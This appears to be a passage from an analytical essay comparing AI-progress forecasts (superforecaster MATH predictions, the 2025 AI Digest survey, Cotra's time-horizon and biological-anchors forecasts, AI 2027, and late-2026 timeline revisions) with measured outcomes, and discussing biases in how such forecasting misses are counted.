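The superforecasters seem to have been cautious and relying on outdated information when they first forecast MATH scores. They gave a 5 percent chance that the best score would exceed 55 percent in 2024, but Minerva reached 50.3 percent around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Exponential growth bias could have contributed, but the published results don't include enough of the participants' reasoning to test this.

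Individual participants also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not clearly beat it. This supports trend extrapolation less than it seems to, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use these scores to tell which group is right about the rest of the century.

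### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 drew 421 respondents, mostly junior people with some experience of AI. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the starting values include o3's scores where they set the record.

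| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

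SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of a misread curve. If the maximum score is about 90 percent, the starting score of 71.7 was already well past the steepest part of the S-curve. Some respondents nevertheless argued that benchmarks fill up quickly once scores reach the steep part, and predicted scores close to the maximum. To reach 88, the ratio of solved to unsolved usable tasks would have had to grow by a factor of about 11, but it grew by a factor of 2.3. Respondents also expected developers to train hard for this test, so the curve was only one reason for the overestimate.

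On Cybench, respondents paid too little attention to the trend. Several said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Yet the respondents already expected very fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

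In January, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, invited forecasts for a 2026 survey. The survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up developers, and public opinion. Nobody can fully score the forecasts until the year ends.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, and her revenue forecast was much too low. In the same post, she predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and about 40 hours.

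In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra explains the 24-hour forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, which Cotra raised to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. After Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate in February, Cotra withdrew the forecast and guessed over 100 hours instead.

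The original forecast implied a doubling time of about five and a half months. With the four-month doubling time that METR's newer data suggested, the same starting point gives about 46 hours by the end of 2026. The work-week tasks that models could reportedly finish by November are close to that faster trend. Cotra cited the long-run trend as the basis for the forecast, so the miss counts as a plot-reading error that gave too much weight to the slope before a trend break. The replacement forecast of over 100 hours may prove too high, though METR has changed its tasks since then, which complicates the comparison.

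In August, Cotra checked ten more predictions from January in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each, Cotra had given AI either an 80 or a 20 percent chance of being able to do a particular task by the end of the year. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule. Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had answered more than a dozen open research questions. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising a 100-guest wedding. Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, but noted that tasks chosen for being easy to specify are also easier for AI.

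### AI 2027 and other forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027 was a scenario with dated numbers, so it could be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

The 65 percent figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent on the February data, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. An article in Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent mainly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that the speed-up AI gave to software research was only 17 percent of what the scenario implied. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, a better sign of real-world value, had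 since overtaken the prediction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall in research speed-up mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. They also predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. This resembles the survey's overestimate, though they don't say in their grading whether they had relied on the same reading of the S-curve.

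For time horizons, the forecasters had published a graph with a wrongly drawn curve. METR's 80 percent horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model the graph was supposed to represent. Anyone who used the graph to check the forecast would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule when it was almost exactly on schedule.

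The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was also faster than the team's median expectations. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Progress slower than the scenario is therefore weaker evidence against their beliefs than it first appears.

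Company leaders' claims are harder to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) follows news about several, including a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025 and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. Amodei's claim was much too fast if it covered all the world's software, but much closer if it covered only the leading AI companies. Agents did enter some companies' work in 2025, mostly for coding, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose assistants struggled to attract users. Neither claim is tied to a published plot, so neither can be attributed to a misreading under the strict test.

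### Biological anchors, input by input

Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report forecast when developers would be able to afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of the brain. It then projected spending on training, the price of compute, and algorithmic progress.

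Scott Alexander compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her forecasts for spending and prices were close, which is impressive given how much data centre construction followed. Her report did not account for training runs getting longer, which also added compute. Its big error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Alexander reports that Cotra assumed efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, and that it improved by about 200 percent.

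Cotra's main source for that input was a trend fitted to six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that doesn't yet exist.

Two separate mistakes caused the shortfall. Measured in multiples, the adjustment for caution accounts for about 30 percent of it, and the trend itself for the rest. Cotra read the plot correctly, but the plot showed progress towards an old and easy target. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. Roodman and Bye's price data show a similar pattern.

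The effect on dates is large. Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, with compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency 3-fold. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes just under six years. If compute grows at the same rate but efficiency grows at Cotra's 30 percent a year, it takes nine.

Underestimating algorithmic progress and ignoring longer training runs both made the forecast too slow, so the errors did not cancel. Setting the original compute requirement too low could have offset them, for example if a model of the target size needs more text than Cotra assumed. Alexander thinks the biological comparisons match AI's progress well so far, but this judgement is subjective, and nobody can measure the requirement until such a model exists.

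In 2023 Tom Davidson revised a forecast of artificial general intelligence to include the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Neither date has passed, so the forecast as a whole can't be scored yet, but the rates it used as inputs have already proved too slow.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. It moved them later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

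Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's model originally relied on METR's time horizons. By August, they saw huge weaknesses in that approach, because nobody knows what time horizon the AI being forecast would have or how sharply the trend will steepen (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

A much bigger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

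Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The research speed-up, which had been furthest behind AI 2027 in February, was now five months ahead of it by this estimate.

The 1.7 matches METR's twofold acceleration raised to the power 0.8, the share METR attributed to AI. With the 1.3-fold acceleration that METR also considered plausible, the same calculation gives about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several simple extrapolations, which have such an AI arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these extrapolations draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent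 estimates would be.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind three days later. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The earlier caution came from the argument that models lack basic learning abilities that people use at work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), not from a misread chart.

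Patel's new evidence includes METR's report, the rapid run of AI results in mathematics, and the companies' own figures. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A forecast that extends this rise depends heavily on the curve chosen. If the share was 1 percent in February, a straight line would bring it to 51 percent by the following February, while a logistic curve would bring it to about 92 percent.

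Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation to take longer. He gives a median of 2040 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November. The two disagree most about whether better AI can keep accelerating AI research without much more computing power or data. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that this feedback loop produces an enormous leap within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it over 50 percent.

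Erdil's main objection in that discussion is to this feedback loop, and it doesn't depend on a different chart. Two people can therefore accept every plot of recent progress and still give dates more than a decade apart. Kokotajlo and Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

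### Which misses people remember

A collection of famous misses will overstate how often forecasters are wrong, and may also misrepresent the usual direction of their errors. The MATH result drew much more attention than the same contest's overestimate of progress on altered images. One commenter on Steinhardt's first post wrote that no other post on the forum that year had caused as much worry about AI risk, perhaps for no good reason. Similarly, the S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons became well known because later models overtook it so quickly.

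Scoring forecasts early adds another bias. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, and AI reaches two of them by 2027. A review that year would find two forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast, because the other eight milestones could still arrive by 2030. This bias affects the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament and Cotra's August review, but not questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those in Steinhardt's contest.

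Complete records avoid the first problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. These totals still depend on how hard the predictions were, since a forecaster can raise the hit rate by choosing safe ones.

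The misses are also not all independent. The forecasts from Hypermind and Samotsvety and the superforecasters' first answers all missed because of one model, Minerva, and Cotra and the survey's median respondent both misjudged 2025 revenue. Counting each of these as a separate failure would overstate the evidence that forecasters underestimate progress.
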